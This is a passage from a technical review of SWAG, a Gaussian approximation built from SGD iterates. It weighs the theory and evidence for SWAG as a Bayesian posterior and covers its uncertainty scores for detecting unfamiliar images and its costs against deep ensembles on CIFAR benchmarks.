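Averaging can restore the posterior's shape when the noise is proportional to the curvature. Mandt and colleagues showed that if the iterates are averaged within each pass through the data, the averages from many passes have approximately the posterior covariance. SGD crosses the minimum many times per pass in a steep direction, so its deviations largely cancel, but it drifts slowly in a flat direction, so the average retains most of the deviation.

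Maddox and colleagues describe SWAG as a sample-based Laplace approximation, citing a related theorem about averages over blocks of iterates. SWAG fits its Gaussian to single iterates, which the theorem does not directly cover. They tried estimators based on block averages but saw no improvement. One possible reason is that the result of Mandt and colleagues requires a dataset that is large relative to the ratio between the highest and lowest curvature, and this ratio is very large when some directions are almost flat.

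### Do the assumptions hold for deep networks?

Maddox and colleagues tested two of the assumptions on image networks. They tracked the total gradient noise, tr C, while training VGG-16 and PreResNet-164 on CIFAR-100. It changed early in training but was nearly constant during the later phase with a constant learning rate. This is encouraging, but they acknowledge that the total can stay constant while the noise moves from some weights to others.

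Maddox and colleagues describe the predicted learning rates as too large by a factor of about ten, but some were further off, including one of about 4, compared with 0.1 in practice. They suspect that the formula counts too many dimensions. A large network has millions of weights, but the gradient noise may be confined to far fewer directions. Replacing d with the number of directions that contain noise would lower the predicted rate.

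The assumption that the loss is a quadratic bowl failed more clearly. For a trained PreResNet-164 on CIFAR-100, the Hessian's eigenvalues ranged from −272 to 3580. Each eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along one of the Hessian's principal directions, so a negative one means the loss curves downwards there. SGD had not reached a minimum in that direction, and the formula 1/(Nh) would give a negative variance. Maddox and colleagues also cite evidence that the loss of deep networks is completely flat along some directions.

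Nearly flat directions are a further problem, because SGD with learning rate η needs about 1/(ηh) steps to settle in a direction with curvature h. With batches of 128 images, 140 epochs on CIFAR-10 take about 55,000 steps. At a learning rate of 0.01 without momentum, SGD would not have time to settle in any direction with a curvature below about 0.002. The usual momentum setting of 0.9 speeds this up about tenfold, but SGD still would not settle in the flattest directions. The spread that SWAG records there depends on the length of training as well as on the data.

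More recent theory confirms these problems but suggests that the path of SGD still somewhat resembles a posterior. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) notes that SGD approximates Bayesian inference if its noise is the same everywhere and in every direction, and if the loss has no flat directions. Neither condition holds for neural networks, and SGD can get stuck along a flat direction where a Bayesian learner would not.

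In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) model late training as diffusion through a porous material, in which some regions are easier to reach than others. They conclude that, with reasonable settings, SGD settles locally into a tempered posterior adjusted for which regions it can reach. A tempered posterior is the ordinary one raised to a power, which makes it wider or narrower. They support the diffusion model with experiments on several networks and datasets. This result is more favourable to SWAG, but it applies only locally and does not imply that the iterates have the right width.

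### What the loss looks like along the path

Since the theory does not settle the matter, Maddox and colleagues also examined the loss surface directly. They computed the main eigenvectors of SWAG's covariance matrix for PreResNet-164 on CIFAR-100. These are the directions in which the fitted Gaussian has the most variance. Starting from the SWA average, they moved the weights along one eigenvector at a time and plotted the training loss, including weight decay:

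φ(t) = L(θ_SWA + t × vᵢ/‖vᵢ‖)

Here vᵢ is the eigenvector and t is the distance from the average. The low-loss valley was wider in directions where SWAG had more variance. In the plane of the first two eigenvectors and the plane of the third and fourth, the loss contours lined up well with SWAG's Gaussian. Plots for other networks and for CIFAR-10 looked similar.

These plots are the best evidence that SWAG captures some of the posterior's shape, because they show the actual loss of a deep network and do not depend on the four assumptions. But the comparison is visual and covers only the leading directions.

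Other studies of SGD have found the opposite pattern. *How neural networks find generalizable solutions* (2020) also measured the variance of SGD along the principal directions of its path, and found less variance where the loss was flatter. This held for different batch sizes and learning rates. *Stochastic Gradient Descent and Anomaly of Variance-flatness Relation in Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) summarises the finding as a power law:

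variance ∝ F⁻⁴

F is the width of the valley, measured between the nearest points on either side where the loss reaches e (about 2.72) times its minimum. For a quadratic valley, the posterior variance is proportional to F². If the valley is twice as wide in one direction as in another, the posterior variance in that direction should be four times as large, but under the power law the SGD variance is one-sixteenth as large.

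The one-weight formula, V ≈ ηs²/(2h), shows how this could happen. The variance of SGD depends on the ratio of noise to curvature, so if the noise grows faster than the curvature, SGD spreads most in the steepest directions. *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks* (2023) makes the same point for the general case and derives the inverse relation for linear networks.

*Anti-Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) also reviews several theories that predict almost the same variance in every direction. The proposers of one of these theories confirmed it in experiments. Studies have therefore measured SGD's spread in flat directions as larger than, equal to or smaller than its spread in steep directions.

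Differences in timing may explain part of the disagreement. The inverse relation came from measuring how the weights vary over about one epoch, whereas SWAG compares iterates from the ends of many epochs. Slow drift along flat directions is more visible over many epochs. However, the order of the training images may limit this drift. Each epoch normally uses every image once, so if one batch pushes the weights too far one way, later batches push them back. In a flat direction the gradient hardly changes as the weights move, so these errors nearly cancel by the end of the epoch. SWAG records its iterate at that point, so its variance in flat directions may be too small.

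Maddox and colleagues give a more basic reason to expect SWAG to underestimate the variance in most directions, which is that the path of SGD covers only a tiny part of the weight space. For a network with ten million weights and K = 20 stored deviations, a random direction has on average only two millionths of its squared length in the space those deviations span. The diagonal part of the covariance adds some variance elsewhere, but it comes from the same path.

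The effect of missing variance depends on which directions lack it. Maddox and colleagues cite research suggesting that SGD moves mainly in the directions of highest curvature, where the network's predictions change fastest. If so, SWAG varies the weights in the directions that affect predictions most. But curvature measures this effect only on the training data, so missing variance in flat directions could still make SWAG worse at detecting unfamiliar images.

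### The learning rate sets the width

In the theory of Mandt and colleagues, doubling the learning rate or halving the batch size doubles every variance. Momentum also changes only the scale. The usual setting of 0.9 multiplies the covariance by ten, as would a learning rate ten times higher. The width of SWAG's Gaussian therefore partly reflects settings that practitioners usually choose for fast training or high accuracy.

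Maddox and colleagues ran the rescaling test described in the previous section to separate the width of the Gaussian from the learning rate. The best factor was 0.5, which is the factor needed to correct for the double counting of variances, so the test gave no evidence that this learning rate had made the Gaussian much too narrow. But they compared widths only by the NLL on familiar images, and the best width for detecting unfamiliar images could be different.

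Multiplying the variances by a constant can correct the Gaussian's overall width but not its shape. In the earlier example with noise proportional to curvature, multiplying the SGD variances by 50 would correct the variance in the flat direction but make it about 100 times too large in the steep one. Sampled networks would then often have high loss. Tuning the scale on validation data avoids this by keeping the Gaussian narrow enough for the steep directions, which leaves it too narrow in the flat ones.

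### Comparisons with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

The most direct way to test an approximate posterior is to compare it with samples from the true one. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) converges to the true posterior if run long enough. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) reports long HMC runs on modern networks, using hundreds of specialised chips. Deep ensembles and stochastic-gradient samplers could perform well on new data, but their predictive distributions differed from HMC's. The HMC networks detected out-of-distribution inputs well but were surprisingly inaccurate on altered inputs from familiar classes, so a closer match to the posterior does not help on every task.

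In *Benchmarking Bayesian neural networks and evaluation metrics for regression tasks*, Staber and Da Veiga (2022) compared SWAG itself with HMC on small networks, with 2,651 to 20,501 weights, trained to predict a single number from artificial data. They tried ten learning rates for SWAG and repeated the training on 500 independent datasets to check how often the prediction intervals contained the target value.

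On the first problem, SWAG's predicted functions were among the closest to HMC's, and its average predictions explained 99% of the variance in the test data. But its 95% intervals were far too narrow. They contained the target only 20% of the time at the best learning rate, and 3% of the time at the learning rate with the most accurate predictions. Deep ensembles reached 95%, and MC dropout reached 83% to 85%. SWAG performed similarly on a second problem that included test inputs outside the range of the training data.

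The good and bad results are compatible if SWAG's predictions centre on the right values but vary too little around them. Staber and Da Veiga conclude that SWAG tends to underestimate uncertainty, as one would expect if the path of SGD misses most directions. Their networks are much smaller than CIFAR-10 classifiers and perform a different task, so SWAG may not underestimate uncertainty by the same amount on CIFAR-10. An out-of-distribution detector also only needs to rank images by uncertainty, which it can do well even if every estimate is too small.

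### Failures on small datasets

SWAG can also fail because SGD never settles. *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with small regression networks trained on 50 random subsets of each of five datasets, for up to five training sizes. A SWAG run counted as failed if the loss stopped being a valid number or if the run collected fewer than two sets of weights. The table gives the share of runs that succeeded.

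| Dataset | 30 examples | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 58% | 88% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Energy use of buildings | 76% | 90% | 92% | 94% | – |
| Concrete strength | 86% | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Robot arm (Kin8nm) | 78% | 86% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Yacht resistance | 88% | 98% | 96% | – | – |

Zhan and colleagues attribute the failures to weak and noisy gradients, which let SGD wander instead of staying near a minimum. Their version of SWAG lowered the learning rate during training instead of keeping it constant, so other settings might give different failure rates. CIFAR-10 is also far larger than the training sets on which these runs failed.

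Even in the successful runs on the synthetic data, SWAG's 90% prediction intervals were much too wide on one training set and too narrow on another, with the same initial learning rate and schedule. With 30 training examples, their average width was 8.0, compared with 0.6 for a deep ensemble, and they contained the target 92% of the time only because they were so wide. With 500 examples, the average width fell to 0.4 and the coverage to 56%, about the same as for the ensemble.

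## How sampled networks flag an unfamiliar input

To score an image, SWAG averages the class probabilities from a few dozen sampled networks and converts the average into a single measure of uncertainty. The score is high if the networks' predictions differ or if most of the networks spread their probability across several classes.

### Drawing a network

Maddox and colleagues draw each set of weights with the formula

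θ = θ_SWA + (1/√2) Σ_diag^½ z₁ + D z₂ / √(2(K−1))

Here z₁ contains one random number per weight and z₂ contains K random numbers, all drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Σ_diag^½ multiplies each entry of z₁ by the standard deviation of its weight, and D z₂ is a random linear combination of the K stored deviations. The covariances of the two random terms add up to the SWAG covariance, ½(Σ_diag + DDᵀ/(K−1)). The formula needs only about K multiplications per weight and avoids building the full covariance matrix.

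The earlier example with two weights had θ_SWA = (1.0, 2.0), a variance of 0.02 for each weight, and stored deviations of (0.1, −0.1), (−0.2, 0.2) and (0, 0). If the random draws are z₁ = (1, 0.5) and z₂ = (1, −1, 0.4), the diagonal term is 0.1 × z₁ = (0.10, 0.05). The mixture D z₂ is (0.3, −0.3), and dividing it by √4 gives (0.15, −0.15). Adding both terms to θ_SWA gives sampled weights of (1.25, 1.90), which SGD never visited.

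### Recomputing batch normalisation

Sampled weights do not work well on their own in a network with batch normalisation. This operation standardises each channel, which is one of the network's internal signals:

y = γ (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here x is the channel's value, μ and σ² are its mean and variance, ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are learned parameters. During training, μ and σ² come from the current batch of images. The network also keeps moving averages of both for use at test time. By default, each new batch contributes 10% to these averages, as *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) describes.

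The stored averages are accurate only for the weights that produced them. Suppose a channel had a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1 during training, but has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in a sampled network. Standardising with the stored averages gives values with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 0 and 1. The next layer then receives inputs with the wrong mean and spread, and the errors can build up from layer to layer.

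*REPAIR* (2022) documents a severe version of this problem in networks made by blending the weights of two trained networks. A channel's standard deviation is typically far lower in the blend than in either original. SWAG's samples stay close to a single training path, so the distortion is probably milder, but it still matters. Maddox and colleagues tested two independently trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-100, and new statistics significantly lowered the NLL of both.

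The remedy is to pass training images through the network and record the new means and variances, which requires no labels and changes no weights. For SWA, Izmailov and colleagues make one extra pass over the data after training, because SGD never collects statistics for the averaged weights. SWAG needs new statistics for every sampled network, so Maddox and colleagues reduced the work on ImageNet by using a random 10% of the training images for each sample. *DeepWeightFlow* (2026), a method that generates the weights of whole networks, uses the same kind of recalibration. A practitioner can do all this before any test image arrives, then reuse the same networks for every image.

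### How many networks to sample

The random error in the averaged probabilities shrinks as 1/√S, where S is the number of sampled networks, so halving the error takes four times as many networks. For a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 with K = 20, Maddox and colleagues found that about 3 samples matched the NLL of SWA, while accuracy took about 30 to stabilize, at roughly SWA's level. They used 30 samples in most experiments and suggest choosing the number based on validation results and available computing power. Quint timed SWAG with 50 samples on CIFAR-10.

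Detecting unfamiliar images may need more samples than these tests on familiar images suggest, because a small sample gives a poor estimate of how much the networks disagree. If the probability of a class has variance v under SWAG's Gaussian, the average squared deviation of S samples from their mean has an expected value of v × (S−1)/S. One sample therefore captures none of the variance, three capture two-thirds of it on average, and 30 capture 97%. This reduction is proportionally the same for every image, so on its own it does not change which images have the most variance. Chance is a bigger problem, because three networks may happen to give similar answers for an unfamiliar image even when 30 would show a wide spread.

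### Three ways to score the predictions

The simplest score is the maximum probability in the averaged prediction, where a low value signals an unfamiliar image. Predictive entropy uses all the averaged probabilities p̄₁ to p̄₁₀:

H(p̄) = −(p̄₁ ln p̄₁ + … + p̄₁₀ ln p̄₁₀)

Entropy is zero if one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum of ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, if all ten classes are equally likely.

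Mutual information measures only the disagreement between networks. It is the entropy of the average minus the average entropy of the individual networks:

MI = H(p̄) − (1/S) × [H(p₁) + … + H(p_S)]

In this formula, p₁ to p_S are the complete predictions of the S sampled networks. Raina (2025) explains in *Logit Disagreement* that mutual information is also the amount one would expect to learn about the weights from seeing the image's true label. If all the networks make the same prediction, the label gives no reason to prefer one network over another, so the mutual information is zero.

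The table shows three made-up images, with two classes and three sampled networks.

| Image | Probability of the first class | Average | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and familiar | 0.98, 0.97, 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.098 | 0.096 | 0.002 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.448 | 0.245 |
| Familiar but ambiguous | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

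Entropy separates the unfamiliar image from the clear one but not from the ambiguous one. Mutual information separates it from both.

With two classes, maximum probability and entropy always rank images in the same order, but with ten classes the rankings can differ. Suppose one image has a 50% chance of being a cat and a 50% chance of being a dog, while another has a 50% chance of being a cat and the remaining 50% split evenly over the other nine classes. The maximum probability is 50% for both, but the entropy is 0.69 for the first image and 1.79 for the second.

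Gillis and Trappenberg point out that any score computed from samples can be combined with any method that produces them. Maddox and colleagues used predictive entropy. *Ramifications of Approximate Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Mitros, Pakrashi and Mac Namee, 2020) applies several scores, including all three above, to SWAG and other methods. *URSABench* (Vadera, Cobb and colleagues, 2020) uses knowledge uncertainty, the part of the total uncertainty that comes from disagreement among the sampled networks. Two papers may therefore report different AUROCs for SWAG partly because they scored its predictions differently.

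### Why entropy can beat mutual information

In theory, mutual information should detect unfamiliar inputs better than predictive entropy, which is also high for familiar but ambiguous inputs, such as a blurry photograph of a cat. Raina notes that mutual information has nevertheless tended to do worse. Raina and Schmah (2025) compared the two on CIFAR-10 in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*. They trained a ResNet-18 with variational inference instead of SWAG. Variational inference learns a mean and a variance for each weight. They started from ImageNet weights, trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and drew 500 samples from the resulting network. The table shows the AUROC, with an ordinary fine-tuned network for comparison.

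| Unfamiliar images | Ordinary network, entropy | Bayesian network, predictive entropy | Bayesian network, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 90.8% | 91.1% | 79.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.7% | 83.4% | 78.4% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 92.5% | 93.4% | 60.8% |
| Textures | 95.9% | 96.9% | 56.4% |

The Bayesian network's predictive entropy was the best of the three scores on every set, but it beat the ordinary network by at most about one percentage point, so a single network already provided most of the signal. Mutual information was not much better than guessing on scenes and textures.

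This ranking does not hold everywhere. When Raina and Schmah trained a small network on only 500 handwritten digits, mutual information detected Japanese characters with an AUROC of 86.1%, compared with 75.3% for predictive entropy. Other measures of spread may give similar results to mutual information. In *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026), replacing mutual information with the standard deviation of the predictions changed the AUROC by at most 0.5 percentage points for a deep ensemble and four Bayesian networks.

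One likely reason for entropy's advantage on CIFAR-10 is that most of the test images are clear, so an ambiguous prediction is a useful clue that an image is unfamiliar. Mutual information leaves out this ambiguity. Raina observes that entropy can do poorly when the familiar data are noisy.

The softmax can also obscure disagreement between networks. With two classes, one network's logit for a class may exceed the other logit by 10, and a second network's by 15. The networks then give that class probabilities of 99.995% and 99.99997%, so the mutual information is almost zero despite the large difference in logits. Raina therefore measured disagreement in the largest logit. These scores clearly beat mutual information in a range of experiments and performed about as well as predictive entropy.

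Entropy also helps with SWAG because it does not depend entirely on the fitted covariance. If the sampled networks vary too little, mutual information falls towards zero for every image, but the entropy of their average prediction still includes the uncertainty of the individual networks.

### When the sampled networks disagree

Whether SWAG's networks disagree about an image depends on which weights the prediction relies on. For small changes in the weights, the output f for an image x is approximately

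f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ_SWA) + J(x)(θ − θ_SWA)

J(x) is the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. If the weights have covariance Σ, the covariance of the outputs is then approximately

J(x) Σ J(x)ᵀ

*Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning Classification by the Delta Method* (2019) describes epistemic uncertainty as a combination of how sensitive the output is to the weights and how uncertain the weights are. High sensitivity to some weights adds no uncertainty if those weights have no variance.

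For a single output, J(x) is one row of sensitivities, g. Inserting SWAG's covariance gives

variance ≈ ½ × [g₁²σ₁² + g₂²σ₂² + …] + [(g·D₁)² + … + (g·D_K)²] / (2(K−1))

The first term comes from the diagonal variances σ₁², σ₂² and so on. It is large if the output is sensitive to weights that moved a lot during training. The second term is large if g lines up with one or more of the K stored deviations.

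In the two-weight example, suppose the output for a familiar image depends on the sum of the weights, which stayed constant during training, and the output for an unfamiliar image depends on their difference. SWAG gives the sum a variance of 0.02 and the difference a variance of 0.07, so the output has a standard deviation of 0.14 for the familiar image and 0.26 for the unfamiliar one. SWAG-Diagonal gives both the sum and the difference a variance of 0.04, so the spread of its outputs does not distinguish the two images.

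The best weight directions for detection change predictions on unfamiliar images but not on familiar ones. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) shows that the kernel of a fixed dataset's Jacobian is the set of directions in which very small weight changes do not affect any prediction on that dataset. Moving the weights in these directions can still change predictions for images outside the dataset.

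SWAG may have little variance in directions that affect the output only on unfamiliar inputs. An extreme example is a weight that matters only when a certain texture appears, when no training image contains that texture. The training data give this weight no gradient, so weight decay shrinks it to nearly zero and keeps it there, and SWAG gives it almost no variance. Since the data contain no information about the weight, the true posterior would be as wide as the prior in this direction. Networks drawn from the true posterior could therefore disagree widely about a photograph with the texture, while SWAG's networks would all ignore the texture.

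*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) avoids this blind spot by giving every weight the same variance and no covariances. The uncertainty score is then the sum of the squared sensitivities, g₁² + g₂² + …, and needs no sampling. The paper argues that estimated covariances can introduce worse distortions than assuming equal variances does. This concern is reasonable for SWAG, given the doubts about whether SGD's path has the shape of the posterior. But assuming equal variances also discards the useful information in the path. In the two-weight example, an output that depends on the sum of the weights gets the same score as one that depends on their difference.

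The formula J(x) Σ J(x)ᵀ is approximate because it assumes small changes in the weights. Quint checked a similar approximation for a different way of perturbing networks, using models of simulated robots. It was accurate only for perturbations about 30 to 300 times smaller than those in the experiments, although it still correlated with the actual disagreement. The approximation may be more or less accurate for SWAG's perturbations than for Quint's.

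Disagreement among the sampled networks raises the entropy because the softmax is curved. Suppose there are two classes and the SWA network gives two images the same logit lead of 4, for a probability of 98.2% and an entropy of 0.090. For the familiar image, two sampled networks give leads of 3.5 and 4.5. Their average probability is 98.0%, and its entropy is almost unchanged at 0.099. For the unfamiliar image, the leads are 1 and 7. The probabilities are 73.1% and 99.9%, which average to 86.5% and give an entropy of 0.396, so SWAG distinguishes two images that the SWA network scores identically.

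### What sampling adds on CIFAR-10

Maddox and colleagues measured how much of SWAG's benefit on familiar images comes from averaging the weights and how much from sampling around the average. The table shows the NLL on CIFAR-10 test images, averaged over three runs. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number chosen on validation data, which can correct general overconfidence without sampling. The ensemble of iterates averages the predictions of the networks SWAG uses to build its Gaussian.

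| Method | VGG-16 | PreResNet-164 | Wide ResNet-28-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SGD | 0.329 | 0.181 | 0.129 |
| SWA | 0.262 | 0.145 | 0.108 |
| SWA with temperature scaling | 0.248 | 0.135 | 0.106 |
| Ensemble of SGD iterates | 0.188 | 0.131 | 0.186 |
| SWAG | 0.202 | 0.123 | 0.112 |

For PreResNet-164, averaging the weights lowered the NLL by 0.036, and sampling lowered it by another 0.022. Accuracy hardly changed between SWA (96.09%) and SWAG (96.03%), so sampling improved the predicted probabilities but not the choice of label. Temperature scaling achieved less than half that gain, which suggests that SWAG does more than lower confidence equally on all images. For VGG-16, sampling lowered the NLL almost as much as averaging did, but the ensemble of iterates did better than SWAG.

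Sampling made the Wide ResNet's NLL slightly worse, and the difference was larger than the variation between runs. After SWA, this network had little overconfidence left to correct. Its expected calibration error was 0.9%, compared with 2.0% for PreResNet-164 and 4.1% for VGG-16.

Sampling did help the same Wide ResNet when the images came from a different source. Maddox and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 networks on STL-10, which shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. SWAG lowered the Wide ResNet's NLL from 1.005 to 0.871, while temperature scaling lowered it only to 0.971. Sampling can therefore be useful on changed images even when it brings no gain on familiar ones. But because most of the classes are shared, this mainly tests the probabilities given to known classes, not the ability to detect unknown ones.

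## What SWAG costs and gives up beside a deep ensemble

SWAG needs one training run, while a deep ensemble of five networks needs five. But SWAG usually stores more numbers and evaluates more networks for each prediction. Its samples also come from a single basin of the loss, whereas independent runs tend to end in different basins.

### Training

Quint measured the costs on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, an image network with about 11 million weights. The table includes two other methods that start from one trained network: the Laplace approximation for the last layer, and Quint's own method, which randomly changes one layer and adjusts the next to compensate.

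| Method | Training | Work after training | Storage | Prediction per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG, 50 samples | one run | 55.8 s | 980 MiB | 7.33 ms |
| Last-layer Laplace, 50 samples | one run | 15.6 s | – | 7.68 ms |
| Quint's method, 50 networks | one run | at most about 100 s | 43 MiB | 7.53 ms |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 400,500 s | none | 2,133 MiB | 7.26 ms |
| Deep ensemble of 5 (derived) | 40,050 s | none | 214 MiB | 0.73 ms |

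One ordinary training run took 8,010 seconds and produced a network of 42.7 MiB. In the last row, the training time and storage are five times these figures, and the prediction time is a tenth of that for 50 networks. Quint also calculated the training time and storage for the ensemble of 50 by multiplying the figures for a single network.

Quint lists SWAG's training as one trajectory fit but gives no time for it. If it takes as long as an ordinary run, SWAG needs about 8,066 seconds (2.2 hours) in total, compared with 11.1 hours for the ensemble of five. This saves computation but not always waiting time, since someone with five GPUs can train all five networks at once.

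SWAG takes no more training than an ordinary run if it collects its iterates during the later part of a normal schedule, as in the 2019 experiments on CIFAR. Starting from a finished network requires extra training. In *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) trained a small Wide ResNet for up to 100 epochs and then ran SGD for another 100 to collect the iterates, which roughly doubled the training. For a larger Wide ResNet, they added 25 epochs to a schedule of 200.

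Choosing SWAG's learning rate can take even more compute. Jordahn and colleagues tried 21 rates for each trained network. For the small Wide ResNet, that meant about 2,100 extra epochs per network, enough to train 21 more networks. A practitioner could run the search once and reuse the result, but a fair comparison with a deep ensemble should include the compute used for the search.

The work after training takes much less time than training itself. Quint's 55.8 seconds come to about 1.1 seconds per sampled network. Recomputing the batch-normalisation statistics on all 45,000 training images would take longer. At the measured prediction speed, one network needs about 6.5 seconds to process them, so 50 networks would need about five and a half minutes, or about 4% of a training run.

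### Storage and prediction

SWAG's 980 MiB is about 23 times the size of one network. With the usual K = 20, SWAG stores the mean, the mean square and 20 deviations, which together are the size of 22 networks. Keeping the original trained network would make 23. This is only a plausible explanation, because Quint does not break down the total.

A user can also draw the networks once, save them and delete the Gaussian. Fifty networks would take up more space than the Gaussian, but any number up to 22 would take up less. Five would need the same storage and prediction time as a deep ensemble of five, but only one training run. Their predictions would be worse, as the next comparison shows.

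Disk storage is also separate from GPU memory. Maddox and colleagues point out that SWAG's extra vectors do not have to be on the GPU during training. In Quint's measurements with 50 networks, peak GPU memory was 5,360 MiB for SWAG and 4,072 MiB for the deep ensemble.

Prediction time depends almost entirely on the number of networks, so SWAG with 50 samples takes about ten times as long per image as an ensemble of five. SWAG saves about 32,000 seconds of training but adds 6.6 milliseconds per image. If training and prediction run on the same hardware, the ensemble uses less total computing time after about 4.8 million images. SWAG is therefore a better choice than a deep ensemble for a model that is retrained often and used little, but not for one that will serve many users for a long time.

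### How many networks one SWAG run is worth

Maddox and colleagues compared SWAG with deep ensembles on CIFAR-100, using PreResNet-164.

| Method | Training runs | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of 3 | 3 | 0.6922 |
| SWAG | 1 | 0.6595 |
| Deep ensemble of 5 | 5 | 0.6478 |
| Ensemble of 3 SWAG runs | 3 | 0.6178 |

One SWAG run had a lower negative log-likelihood (NLL) than an ensemble of three ordinary networks, and its NLL was close to that of an ensemble of five. Maddox and colleagues attribute SWAG's lead over the ensemble of three to better calibration, because they consider that ensemble's 82.1% accuracy high.

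Better calibration is useful, but temperature scaling can often provide much of it with almost no extra computation. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, showed that the ranking of methods by NLL can change with the temperature, so they compared each method at its best temperature. They split the test set into random halves, chose the temperature on one half and measured the NLL on the other, then averaged the results over five such splits.

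They then expressed each method as a deep-ensemble equivalent, which is the size of the smallest deep ensemble that does at least as well:

DEE(S) = the smallest size l ≥ 1 for which NLL of an ensemble of l ≤ NLL of the method with S samples

Ashukha and colleagues measure both NLLs after temperature scaling and interpolate linearly between whole numbers of networks. For example, if ensembles of two and three networks have NLLs of 0.180 and 0.170, a method with an NLL of 0.174 is equivalent to 2.6 networks. To have enough networks for the comparison, they trained 128 for each of four architectures on each of the two CIFAR datasets, 1,024 in all.

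The table shows the results for SWAG with K = 20.

| Data and network | 5 samples | 10 samples | 50 samples | 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| CIFAR-10, PreResNet-110 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10, PreResNet-164 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet-28-10 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-100, PreResNet-110 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
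| CIFAR-100, PreResNet-164 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 3.8 |

With 100 samples, SWAG performed as well as a deep ensemble of between two and six networks, which was good for a method confined to one basin. On CIFAR-10, with the same number of samples, MC dropout, variational inference and a Laplace approximation were equivalent to between 1.1 and 2.6 networks.

The 2019 comparison used the network and dataset in the last row. Linear interpolation between its NLLs for three and five networks suggests that SWAG matches an ensemble of about 4.5 networks. This estimate is slightly too high, because the fourth network in an ensemble usually helps more than the fifth. Ashukha and colleagues' figure for 50 samples is lower, at 3.6. Temperature scaling could explain the difference if it helps ordinary ensembles more than it helps SWAG, but the two studies also trained their networks differently.

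SWAG looks weaker than a deep ensemble when each method evaluates only five networks per image. Five SWAG samples were equivalent to 1.3 to 2.3 independently trained networks, partly because a single sample tends to be worse than an ordinary network. For the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, one SWAG sample had an average error rate of 4.98%, compared with 3.70% for ordinary training. Averaging five samples lowered the error to 3.53%, while five independent networks reached 3.11%.

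A user limited to one training run can also use test-time augmentation, a simpler method that runs one ordinary network on several randomly shifted or mirrored copies of the image and averages the predictions. It requires no extra training or storage. The next table lists the NLL on CIFAR-10 after temperature scaling. Every row except the first uses ten network evaluations per image.

| Method | VGG-16 | PreResNet-110 | PreResNet-164 | Wide ResNet |
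|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, original image only | 0.223 | 0.150 | 0.144 | 0.125 |
| One network, ten altered copies | 0.174 | 0.134 | 0.128 | 0.114 |
| SWAG, ten samples | 0.171 | 0.139 | 0.128 | 0.105 |
| SWAG, ten samples, one altered copy each | 0.166 | 0.135 | 0.126 | 0.107 |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 0.148 | 0.112 | 0.107 | 0.095 |

SWAG clearly beat test-time augmentation only on the Wide ResNet. On VGG-16 it was slightly better, on PreResNet-164 they were equal, and on PreResNet-110 SWAG was worse. A single ordinary network with test-time augmentation therefore gave much of SWAG's benefit on familiar images, at least with ten evaluations. The deep ensemble was well ahead on all four architectures.

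These results date from 2020 and cover only familiar images. They do not give an equivalent ensemble size for detecting unfamiliar images, where disagreement between networks may matter more.

### One basin or several

Additional SWAG samples soon help very little. Going from 50 to 100 samples raised SWAG's deep-ensemble equivalent on CIFAR-10 by only 0.1 or 0.2, because the samples share one set of average weights and one basin, and so make many of the same mistakes.

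A simple model shows the effect. Consider the probability that a network gives to an image's true label. Suppose its error has variance σ² across networks, and that the errors of any two networks have correlation ρ. The average over S networks then has an error with variance

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/S)

Averaging more networks shrinks the second term but not the first. Suppose, with invented values, that ρ is 0.8 for samples from one basin and 0.4 for independent runs. Averaging five independent runs then leaves 52% of the original variance, while averaging fifty samples from the basin leaves about 80%, and more samples can't bring it below 80%.

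The same problem affects the detection of unfamiliar images. If small changes to the weights don't change a confident wrong label, all the SWAG samples give that label and the entropy stays low. A second training run from a different random start may give another label, which would reveal the uncertainty.

Ashukha and colleagues found indirect evidence that multiple basins matter by comparing SWAG with snapshot ensembles. A snapshot ensemble also follows one long SGD path, but it repeatedly raises the learning rate and lowers it almost to zero, saving one network at the end of each cycle. Earlier studies of these paths suggest that raising the learning rate moves SGD into new basins. On CIFAR-10, snapshot ensembles of 100 saved networks performed as well as 17 to 100 independent networks, depending on the architecture, while SWAG performed as well as 2.0 to 4.6.

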